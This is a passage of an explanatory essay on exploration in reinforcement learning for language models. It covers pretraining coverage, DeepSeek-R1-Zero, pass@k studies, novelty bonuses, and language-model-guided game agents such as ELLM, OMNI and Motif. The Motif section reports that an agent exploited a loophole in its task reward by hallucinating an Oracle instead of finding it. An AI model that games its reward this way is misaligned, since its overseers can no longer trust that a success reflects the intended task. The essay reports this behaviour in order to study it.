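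Jiang says that "pretraining is exploration", but he uses "exploration" broadly, for any process that decides which data a learner will see. In the narrower sense of trying things to find out what works, the people who wrote the text did the exploring. Each developer who pretrains a model has to pay for computing power, but none has to repeat the writers' failed attempts.

After pretraining, reinforcement learning still requires choosing which problems to learn from, which Jiang calls world sampling, and which attempts to make at each problem, which he calls path sampling. In GRPO, developers usually choose the problems, and the attempts are random samples from the model. If a developer uses all the compute on a few problems, the model may learn to solve only those, but with too little compute on each problem, it may never find a solution to reinforce.

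Jiang thinks path sampling has a fairly clear objective, reducing the model's uncertainty, but the best methods for this require too much computation for language models. World sampling has no such objective, because the number of possible problems is unlimited and someone has to choose among them. He does have evidence that better exploration helps in video games. On Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, he and his co-authors doubled an existing algorithm's performance on new levels by giving it a stronger exploration strategy. He admits that few similar attempts with language models have succeeded.

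### Coverage and the cost of finding a good answer

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a more precise version of the claim that pretraining pays for exploration. Their result depends on coverage, which is how much probability the pretrained model gives to good answers. If $T$ is the number of answers an algorithm has to draw from the model during training, then, again ignoring constants,

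$$T \gtrsim \min\left\{C,\;e^{R/\beta}\right\},\qquad C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi^{*}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the target policy, the one training aims for. If the target policy produces a proof with probability one half and the pretrained model produces it with probability one in two million, $C$ is at least a million. Foster and colleagues interpret $C$ as roughly the number of answers one must sample from the pretrained model to get a good one.

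The second term is there because developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $R$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the second term is about 22,000. The target policy then never makes an answer more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was after pretraining, which rules out a target like the one in the example.

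The proof assumes a single good answer among a huge number of others. An algorithm can draw answers from the pretrained model until the good one appears, which takes about $C$ draws. It can also search through possible settings of the model for one that makes the good answer likely, which takes time exponential in the number of features the model uses. Every algorithm of the kind covered by the proof needs at least one of these: about $C$ draws or exponential time.

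With poor coverage, learning takes a lot of computing power, but not necessarily a lot of feedback. SpannerSampling, an algorithm designed by Foster and colleagues, draws many answers but gets feedback only on those unlike the ones it has already tried. It would be most useful where checking an answer is slow or costs money, as when a chemist has to run an experiment.

Under some further assumptions, an algorithm can also explore one step at a time, so it needs good coverage of single tokens rather than whole answers. In the 20-step example, a learner that could check each step and retry it until it was right would need about 1.4 tries per step, or 29 in all, compared with 1,250 complete attempts. A proof checker such as Lean can reject an invalid step at once, but it doesn't show whether a valid step makes progress toward a proof.

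The theorem applies to a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. Reinforcement learning can change every layer of a real model, and the theorem doesn't rule out that this helps the model avoid the bound.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed with DeepSeek-R1-Zero how much the loop could improve a model with good coverage. The developers applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on solutions that people had written. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored, which is close to Silver and Sutton's complaint about human data.

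A program gave the model one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between specified markers. It checked mathematical answers against stored ones and ran code on test cases. It did not score the content of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the developers left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. They also avoided using a neural network as a judge because the model might learn to exploit it.

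Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its own work, often using the word "wait". Some of the improvement came suddenly after 8,200 steps, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length.

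What DeepSeek calls pure reinforcement learning started from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. These included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many worked solutions. According to the appendix of DeepSeek's report, this is why the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may also have learned indirectly from those models.

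The starting score of 15.6% shows that the coverage was good. At that success rate, 16 attempts at a question include at least one correct answer 93% of the time. People had also supplied most of the questions, including 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science. The model made 16 attempts at every question regardless of its uncertainty, whether it always succeeded or always failed.

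To make the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers returned to the pretrained model and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most of these began as correct solutions by R1-Zero, which human annotators and another language model rewrote in a more natural style. This training alone brought the model to 59.0% on the AIME. A few thousand examples could hardly have taught it that much mathematics, so it had probably learned much of what it needed in pretraining. Reinforcement learning and further training raised its score to 79.8%. But on a Chinese olympiad it scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes an earlier version's lower scores to the small number of examples, though the more human style may also have contributed.

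*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the report, concludes that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". According to the paper, unlocking this potential takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

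If training unlocks a potential that is already there, the pretrained model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. In one experiment they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and kept 821 others for testing:

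| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning is far more likely to be right on its first attempt, but the base model solves more problems when each is given 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, with models of up to 32 billion weights.

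Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts before training. Afterwards, it solves eight of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 72%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 80%. Training made the approaches that work on the eight problems so much more likely that the model no longer produces the ones the other two need.

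Yue and colleagues give further reasons to think that reinforcement learning added little. On the AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed and failed several that the base model had solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this comparison covered only two problems. Distillation, or training on another model's solutions, can by contrast widen the range of problems a model can solve. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

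They attribute the difference from Go to the prior a language model gets from pretraining. The model needs pretraining to find any reward, but nearly all its attempts then resemble what pretraining made likely. Most attempts that don't are nonsense and earn no reward, so training discourages them. They suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment as possible solutions, and cite Silver and Sutton's paper.

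The evidence that reinforcement learning adds little to a model's abilities is stronger than the evidence that it reduces them. The losses in the table are only a few points and vary with the algorithm. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms. One, Reinforce++, raised pass@256 on the test problems slightly, to 69.7%, and none produced a large gain.

Calling a problem solvable because one attempt in 256 succeeds is also generous. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually solve anything, but argue that the base model succeeds within a realistic number of attempts. This is true, but only the first attempt matters to a user who asks once and can't check the answer, so the rise in pass@1 is a real gain in ability for that user.

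### Lucky answers and longer training

Pass@k has a more serious problem in mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times on each problem would hit the right answer at least once on about 64% of them.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level questions, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the model trained with reinforcement learning had one for 23. On the AIME, after they removed questions that were easy to guess and one unclear case, the base model had a sound solution for five of six problems and the trained model for four. These checks suggest that guessing doesn't explain the result, but they cover few problems.

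Reading a model's reasoning to check it is also less reliable than it sounds. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One of them adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer, 73, is correct.

In a 2025 reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one on the AIME however many attempts they allowed. This suggests that the untrained model's lead at high $k$ owes more to luck than Yue and colleagues found when they checked by hand, as long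 as the judge didn't favour the trained model's tidier style.

The amount of training may matter too. Yue and colleagues' run lasted 450 steps, compared with DeepSeek's 10,400, and they leave open whether much longer training would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on tasks ranging from mathematics to logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so its coverage was unusually good for its size.

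The disagreement continued in June 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title is a yes to Yue and colleagues' question. A curriculum is a sequence of problems that gets harder as the learner improves. Simple arithmetic shows why one might help. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.7 solves a 5-step problem about once in six attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If practice raises the probability to 0.9, and the skill carries over to longer problems, the model will solve a 20-step problem about once in eight attempts.

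The same arithmetic blurs the distinction between gaining a new ability and sharpening an old one. On a 60-step problem, the model succeeds about once in two billion attempts before this practice and once in 560 afterwards. For practical purposes it has gained an ability, although training only made each familiar step more reliable. Much of the mathematics in the previous section could be of this kind, since a long proof can be new even if every step is standard. It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning can also supply a step that pretraining made very unlikely, and pass@k on problems with known answers doesn't settle that question.

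### Rewarding unfamiliar answers

One way to get past the prior is to pay the model for departing from it. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, add a novelty bonus to the reward for a correct answer. They represent each answer by a list of numbers, $h_i$, taken from the model's internal state as it processes the text. The bonus for answer $i$ in a group is

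$$b_i=h_i^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_j h_j h_j^{\top}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable and $I$ is the identity matrix. The bonus is large when an answer's numbers point in a direction that few others in the group share. For example, suppose that each list has only two numbers and $\lambda$ is 1. Fifteen answers use algebra and have the list (1, 0), while one uses geometry and has (0, 1). Each algebraic answer gets a bonus of 1/16, and the geometric one gets 1/2.

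Tuyls and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with a novelty bonus and compared it with one trained by ordinary GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, their model needed about 80 attempts to match the GRPO model's score with 256. The GRPO model again scored below the untrained model when both had many attempts. The bonus removed this loss but slightly lowered scores with very few attempts. The untrained model gave the bonus-trained model's answers a lower probability than its own answers, and gave the GRPO model's answers a higher one. Training with the bonus had therefore moved the model away from its prior, though an answer can be improbable only because of its wording, without containing a new idea.

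They also used the bonus without any training, to choose which of many sampled answers to send to the checker. With a 14-billion-weight model, this more than halved the number of checks needed on most tasks, and it helped most on the hardest questions. It doesn't save computing power, because the model still has to write all the answers first. Foster and colleagues' theory allows this tradeoff.

The bonus helped strong models far more than weak ones, and it made some of the weakest worse. Tuyls and colleagues suggest that weak models have poorer internal representations. If so, even a method meant to move a model away from its prior relies on what pretraining taught it about which answers really differ. The bonus also stopped helping when the researchers made the sampling much more random, probably because incoherent answers look novel too. Learners rewarded for surprise have the same problem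 with random motion, such as a leaf blowing in the wind.

In simpler learning problems, a bonus of this form measures how uncertain a prediction about a new case would be, so it comes closer to curiosity than random sampling does. But during training, the bonus compares an answer only with the others in the current group. If the model writes the same unusual proof a week later, it can earn the same bonus again, even though it has nothing left to learn from the proof.

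### A model that sets its own problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without human solutions but still used human questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues removed the human questions as well. A single language model both invents small programming tasks and tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter runs the code to check the answers. In each task, the model must predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.

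The model earns one reward for solving tasks and another for inventing good ones. If $s$ is the share of attempts in which it solves a task, the reward for inventing that task is $1-s$, except that a task it never solves earns nothing. A task it always solves also earns nothing, and one it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. The model therefore tends to set problems that it can solve only occasionally, and these get harder as it improves. Zhao and colleagues reported that models trained this way did better overall on tests of mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems.

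The "zero data" in the method's full title describes only the reinforcement learning. The model had already learned Python, and what a programming exercise looks like, from code that people wrote. Without that, it would almost never write a program that runs, let alone one that makes a useful exercise. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that pretraining matters, since a starting model with more pretraining on code began with lower scores in mathematics but finished ahead. People also designed the programming language, the three kinds of task and the rule for rewarding them.

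*Absolute Zero* still lets the model's own success rate affect which problem it tries next, a choice that DeepSeek left to its developers. But it rewards difficulty rather than progress. Suppose the model writes a program that scrambles a long number and returns one digit of the result. It could guess the digit about one time in ten, which would earn it a reward of 0.9 for setting the task, and it could keep setting such tasks without getting better at them. Schmidhuber's formula would give no reward for them once the errors stopped falling. Neither rule accounts for whether a task is worth solving, which a model might have learned from what people chose to write about.

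## Using a language model's sense of what is interesting to guide exploration

People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a language model may have learned their tastes as well as their knowledge. In 2023, several research groups tried to use this by having a program explore, usually in a game, and asking a language model what the program should try next. This is the most literal form of borrowed curiosity, and it makes the contribution of human text easier to see than in the previous section, because most of the exploring programs started with no pretraining of their own.

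### The noisy television and other distractions

An agent rewarded for its own surprise can get stuck watching static on a television or a leaf in the wind. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes this "noisy-TV" problem as a thought experiment. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by adding a television to a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably.

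Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the fall in error instead of the error itself, but measuring that fall carelessly brings the problem back. Suppose a program predicting flips of a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, sees heads, and adjusts to 0.6. Its error on that flip has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, so it gets a reward of 0.1, but it is no better at predicting the next flip. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested a reward of this kind in a world where some cells were random. The agent did better than one rewarded for raw surprise, but on average worse than one that explored at random.

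Even a perfect measure of progress can keep an agent busy with endless variations of one task. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. The agent can learn each new arrangement, so it always has more progress to make and never starts cooking.

### Three recommendations in a crafting game

Much of the research uses Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the 22 achievements in Crafter, which depend on one another in a hierarchy up to eight levels deep. A player needs wood to build a table, a table to make a wood pickaxe, and the pickaxe to mine stone, with diamonds at the end of the sequence.

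Imagine a program that has built its first table and has three options, with invented numbers for how well it predicts the result of each:

| Option | Prediction error | Recent fall in error |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a cow wander | 0.75 | 0 |
| Collect a sixth piece of wood | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Make a wood pickaxe | 0.02 | 0 |

The cow moves in one of four directions at random, so the program guesses its move wrong three times in four. The program has only tried to make a pickaxe away from a table, where nothing happened, so it has learned to predict that nothing will happen, and its prediction error is low.

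An agent given a surprise bonus would choose the cow, and one given a learning-progress bonus would choose the sixth piece of wood, then a seventh. A language model trained on players' guides to Minecraft would probably recommend the pickaxe, because the player needs it to get stone, iron and diamonds. Neither number in the table measures what an item makes possible later.

### ELLM: rewarding suggested goals

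Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, built a system called ELLM that works much like this. At each step, a program describes in words what the agent sees and carries. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, receives the description, a list of verbs and the question "What do you do?" It answers with several goals. After the agent acts, another program describes what it did, and the reward is

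$$r=\max_i\,\cos\big(E(c),E(g_i)\big)$$

where $c$ is the description of what the agent did, $g_i$ is one of the suggested goals, and $E$ turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. If the best match is below a threshold, the agent gets nothing. Each goal pays only once per episode. Codex never controls the agent, which has to learn by trial and error how to reach a tree and chop it.

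ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents rewarded only for novelty averaged fewer than three, and agents given an "oracle" reward for every sensible goal reached nine. One of the novelty rewards was the same as the oracle except that it also rewarded senseless goals, such as drinking a tree, so knowing what makes sense accounts for much of the gap. But Du and colleagues had made senseless actions more common by replacing Crafter's all-purpose "do" button with specific actions such as "eat zombie", which gave a language model more of them to rule out.

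About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable, but nearly a third of the goals that earned a reward made no sense. Codex also never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which a language model ought to recommend in the example above. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill. They suggest adding a novelty reward or telling the model what the agent has achieved before. Because Codex was given only the current situation, ELLM would give the same advice to a beginner and to an agent that had already followed it in a thousand earlier games.

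Du and colleagues also tested ELLM on tidying simulated rooms, using another OpenAI model to judge where things belong. The model correctly identified 88 to 94% of the wrong places but only 50 to 88% of the right ones. Some of its mistakes were disagreements about taste. For example, it labelled the living-room table as a right place for a vase, but the people whose answers defined the correct places disagreed.

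### OMNI: filtering out boring tasks

OMNI combines the agent's own learning progress with a language model's judgement. The program tracks how often the agent succeeds at each task, both recently and over a longer period. Leaving out some adjustments for very easy and very hard tasks, its chance of practising task $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i = m_i\,\lvert p_{\text{recent}}-p_{\text{gradual}}\rvert$$

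where the two values of $p$ are the recent and longer-run success rates. The absolute value means that a task the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. GPT-3 sees which tasks the agent already does well and predicts which others people would find interesting. For those $m_i$ is 1, and for boring ones it is 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues used a version of Crafter without the need to survive, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that the agent always failed. If all the interesting and boring tasks showed equal progress, learning progress alone would devote 14% of practice to the interesting ones. With a filter that labelled every task correctly, the share would be 99%. After 100 million steps, the agents had learned to succeed at least a fifth of the time on this many tasks:

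| How the program chose tasks | Interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The filtered agent also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, although it hardly practised them. Skills from the other tasks presumably carried over. For example, an agent that can make an iron pickaxe should be able to collect seven pieces of wood.

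GPT-3 did almost as well as a filter with the correct labels, but the researchers had decided in advance that repetition was boring and had shown GPT-3 examples of the choices they wanted. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can recognise "collect 7 wood" as a variation on "collect wood", and is weaker evidence that it can recognise a promising new direction. In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. That agent learned 13 tasks, while an agent that chose tasks by learning progress learned two and one that chose at random learned none. But the other two agents practised randomly generated tasks of up to ten steps, which were often far too hard, so the result mainly shows that GPT-4 could propose sensible tasks at a suitable level.

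Unlike ELLM's agent, OMNI's agent takes into account what it has yet to learn when choosing what to practise. Zhang and colleagues expect that a program trained to generate tasks the language model calls interesting would eventually find tasks that meet the model's criteria but bore people. They propose correcting the model with new human ratings.

### Motif: turning preferences into a reward

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. Text messages such as "The door opens." appear on 10 to 20% of its screens. The researchers collected messages from an agent trained to maximise the game score, then had Meta's Llama 2 compare them in pairs. From these comparisons they trained a small network to give each message a number $r$, so that the probability of preferring message $a$ to message $b$ is

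$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}}$$

If Llama 2 prefers an opening door to a bumped wall in 88% of comparisons, the door's score is higher by 2. Messages with low scores earn no reward. During play, Motif divides a message's reward by a power of the number of times it has already appeared in the episode, so opening the same door repeatedly soon earns almost nothing.

An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent rushed downstairs into danger, while the Motif agent killed more monsters and survived longer. Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of the gain to rewards that anticipate discovery. Motif rewards the agent for opening a door, whereas a novelty bonus comes only after the agent has reached the new room.

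The usual prompt told Llama 2 to prefer killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the dungeon, so its judgements did not reflect interest alone. The agent still did well without those hints, but not as well as with them. Small changes to the prompt could also redirect the agent. When Llama 2 was asked to favour agents that maximise their gold, the agent collected 106% more gold than it did with the hint-free prompt.

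In one task, the agent earns a reward for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made progress on this task without human demonstrations, and Motif succeeded about 30% of the time with both rewards combined. But the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold, eat the corpse to hallucinate, and then avoid attacking any monster until one looked like the Oracle, which counted as success. An agent trained on the task's reward alone never found this trick, and one trained with a reworded prompt of nearly the same meaning went down the dungeon as intended. So a reward that encouraged sensible play had given the agent the skills to exploit a loophole in the task's reward.

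### Systems since 2023

In Voyager, another 2023 system, GPT-4 played Minecraft by proposing its own tasks, writing programs to carry them out and saving the programs that worked. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) instead used a model's sense of what is interesting to choose which situations an agent should save, so that it could return to them and explore from there. The agent could therefore build on a lucky discovery that nobody had thought to ask for, as long as the model recognised it.

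OMNI's successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), writes each new task and its environment as code, then has a model compare the task with the most similar ones in an archive before accepting it. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) also guided an agent in Crafter and reported more robust performance with hints from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5. Du and colleagues had also found that larger models made better suggestions, so we can't infer much about what current models would recommend from the weak advice of 2023.

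*SENSEI* (2025) takes into account the agent's own uncertainty, which ELLM neglects. A model that understands images compares pictures of the environment and judges which is more interesting. A reward learned from these judgments leads the agent towards interesting situations, where it then explores whatever its own predictions are most uncertain about. In the crafting example, the reward would lead the agent to the table, where it would try actions whose results it was unsure of. By October 2026, using a language model to guide exploration had become a routine component of other systems. For example, *TESS* (2026), a planner for household tasks, uses a language model to choose which room or container to search next.

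### Rules that contradict common sense

A language model's advice rests on how things usually work, so it should be worst where they work differently. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, tested this by changing Crafter's rules. In some of their worlds cows attack, lava is safe to walk on, or mining stone yields diamonds. The percentages below combine success rates across the 22 achievements. The second column is for GPT-4 reasoning step by step, the third for GPT-4 with a library of successful plans modelled partly on Voyager's, and the last for DreamerV3, which learns without a language model:

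| World | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4, plan library | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 8.0 | 8.3 | 14.2 |
| New terrain | 7.6 | 11.9 | 13.0 |
| New rules for materials and tools | 4.6 | 1.5 | 12.1 |
| New survival rules, materials and tools | 1.3 | 1.9 | 15.9 |
| All of these changes | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

DreamerV3 had a million steps of practice in each world and GPT-4 had only a few episodes, so it is fairer to compare how much their scores fell than how high they were. DreamerV3 also did much worse when every rule changed, which suggests that this world is simply harder. The row above it is better evidence, because there DreamerV3 did as well as in the ordinary game while step-by-step GPT-4 lost most of its score. When Tang and colleagues told GPT-4 the new rules, its score rose from 1.3% to 9.2%, so most of its trouble came from not knowing them. The plan library made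 GPT-4 do worse when materials changed, perhaps because it recorded only successes and not which assumptions had failed.

GPT-4 played the game itself in these tests, whereas a learner that only takes a model's advice might recover by discovering the real rules. But if a table requires two diamonds, an ELLM agent would earn no reward for collecting them unless the model suggested it. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (2025) comes closer to testing advice, because it uses a language model to guide another program through household tasks. When the rules were altered, the program never solved three of the four tasks, even when the model had access to the changes.

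These failures also affect models that learn from their own attempts. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced pass@k in unfamiliar environments but not in those close to the pretraining data. Training a model to describe its situation and predict the effects of its actions, before rewarding it for success, helped prevent this drop.

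Nobody appears to have run ELLM, OMNI or Motif with every object renamed. In one experiment, OMNI treated "gather wood" as a repeat of "collect wood", but both phrases are ordinary English. If trees became "daxes" and tables "wugs", the model would have little basis for choosing what to explore. People also depend on such cues. Du and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which players explored a video game much less effectively when the researchers disguised what its objects were. *Mars* provides a partial test with worlds where stone yields diamonds, which amounts to swapping two names. GPT-4's score fell in those worlds too.

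### Discoveries that people would find dull

A model that recommends what people find interesting might also inherit their blind spots. Tenenbaum, Jamnik and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared language models' ratings of mathematics problems with those of people who had studied mathematics at college and of competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting but did not reproduce the spread of opinion, and they matched people's reasons only weakly. In research, a problem that most people find dull may need only one enthusiast to pursue it, and a search guided by a single model's average taste could miss that problem.

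Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, give the best evidence on what such a guide might miss. Their system proposes hypotheses about a dataset, writes code to test them and uses the results to choose what to investigate next. In one version, the search favours hypotheses that GPT-4o calls interesting. In another, it favours hypotheses whose results change GPT-4o's mind. Suppose GPT-4o answers "true" in 8 of 10 samples before the test and in 1 of 10 after seeing the results. Its estimated belief falls from

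$$\frac{1+8}{2+10}=0.75 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1+8+1}{2+20}\approx0.45$$

Because this crosses one half, the hypothesis counts as a surprise and the search explores further in that direction.

People with advanced degrees in science and engineering then rated 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. They found 67% of those from the mind-changing search surprising, compared with 15% from the search for interesting ones. That difference partly follows from the reward, since a search rewarded for surprise should find more surprises. The raters' interest scores are more informative, and they were about equal for the two sets, at 0.73 and 0.74. Asking the model what was interesting gained almost nothing in human interest and produced far fewer surprising hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "interesting" is too vague to guide a search.

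But the raters judged surprise and interest, not later importance, so the result doesn't show that a model's taste makes it overlook important discoveries. A direct test would need findings that people first thought dull and later valued, and a model trained only on text from before they changed their minds. No such test seems to exist.

*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) rewards its explorer for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen, without using a language model to judge which ones matter. The explorer can't finish the games this way, but it regularly finds moves that depend on a particular game's mechanics, including some that an agent built on a pretrained model did not know about or could not perform consistently.

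## Tests of whether language models explore

In most of the systems above, a language model gave advice and another program did the exploring. Researchers have also had the model itself explore, in situations that its training text does not cover. For example, if a new experiment has five unlabelled buttons, the model can only find out which one gives the highest reward by pressing them.

A model whose score depends on exploring may still waste most of its actions, and even one that explores efficiently to win may ignore anything irrelevant to winning. By late 2026 the best models could learn unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people, but there is hardly any evidence of a model exploring without being rewarded or told to.

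### How a learner loses the better option

Suppose one button gives a point 60% of the time and another 40%, but the player doesn't know which is which. A simple learner presses each button once, then always presses the one with the higher average so far. The better button has a 40% chance of failing on its first press, and the worse one has a 40% chance of succeeding, so both happen in 16% of runs. The better button then has an average of 0, while the worse one's average can fall but never reach 0, because it has succeeded once. The learner therefore never presses the better button again.

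Playing for longer doesn't help, because the learner gets no new information about the button it has dropped. Its total failure rate is higher than 16%, since other unlucky starts have the same effect. For example, both buttons might fail at first, and the worse one might then succeed on the next press.

Standard algorithms avoid this trap by returning to rarely tried options. Upper confidence bound (UCB) does this with a bonus like the one in AlphaGo Zero's search. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each option, given the results so far, and picks the option with the highest rate, so it still picks a button that failed on its only press fairly often.

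Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a harder version with five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In each of 100 rounds, the model read a description of the problem and a record of its earlier presses, then chose a button. In five of its ten runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. The simple learner failed this way in 48% of 1,000 runs, and UCB in 2%.

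GPT-4 pressed the button with the highest average in only about half of the rounds, so it was not just behaving like the simple learner. Its median reward over 100 rounds was higher than UCB's, because some runs settled on the best button early by luck and did very well. The problem became clear from its rewards only when Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the game to 500 rounds.

Only one of the tested combinations of model and prompt worked. The prompt gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, a summary of how often it had pressed each button and each button's average reward, and instructions to reason step by step. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in 3% of runs with this prompt. With the raw record in place of the summary, it did so in 12%. Some other prompts produced the opposite failure, in which GPT-4 pressed all five buttons about equally often and never settled on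 one. These models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but the need for a good record of past attempts comes up again in newer tests.

### Combining elements in Little Alchemy 2

A model's prior doesn't help it choose between unlabelled buttons. When there are many options with meaningful names, models can help by suggesting which ones to explore, according to *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025). This resembles the benefit of good coverage in reinforcement learning.

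In the game Little Alchemy 2, the player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3%) produce anything. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compares several models with records from 29,493 people. In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average, GPT-4o found 35, and two Llama models found 25 and 9. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, found 177.

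Pan and colleagues then examined what guided the choices. They measured the uncertainty about an element by how rarely the player had used it:

$$U_e=\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e+1}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of attempts so far and $t_e$ is the number that involved element $e$. Each element also has an estimated empowerment, meaning how many further discoveries it makes possible. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People considered both an element's empowerment and how rarely it had been tried. GPT-4o and the Llama models gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Making the weaker models' output more random led them to try rarely used elements more often, but not to prefer those with high empowerment.

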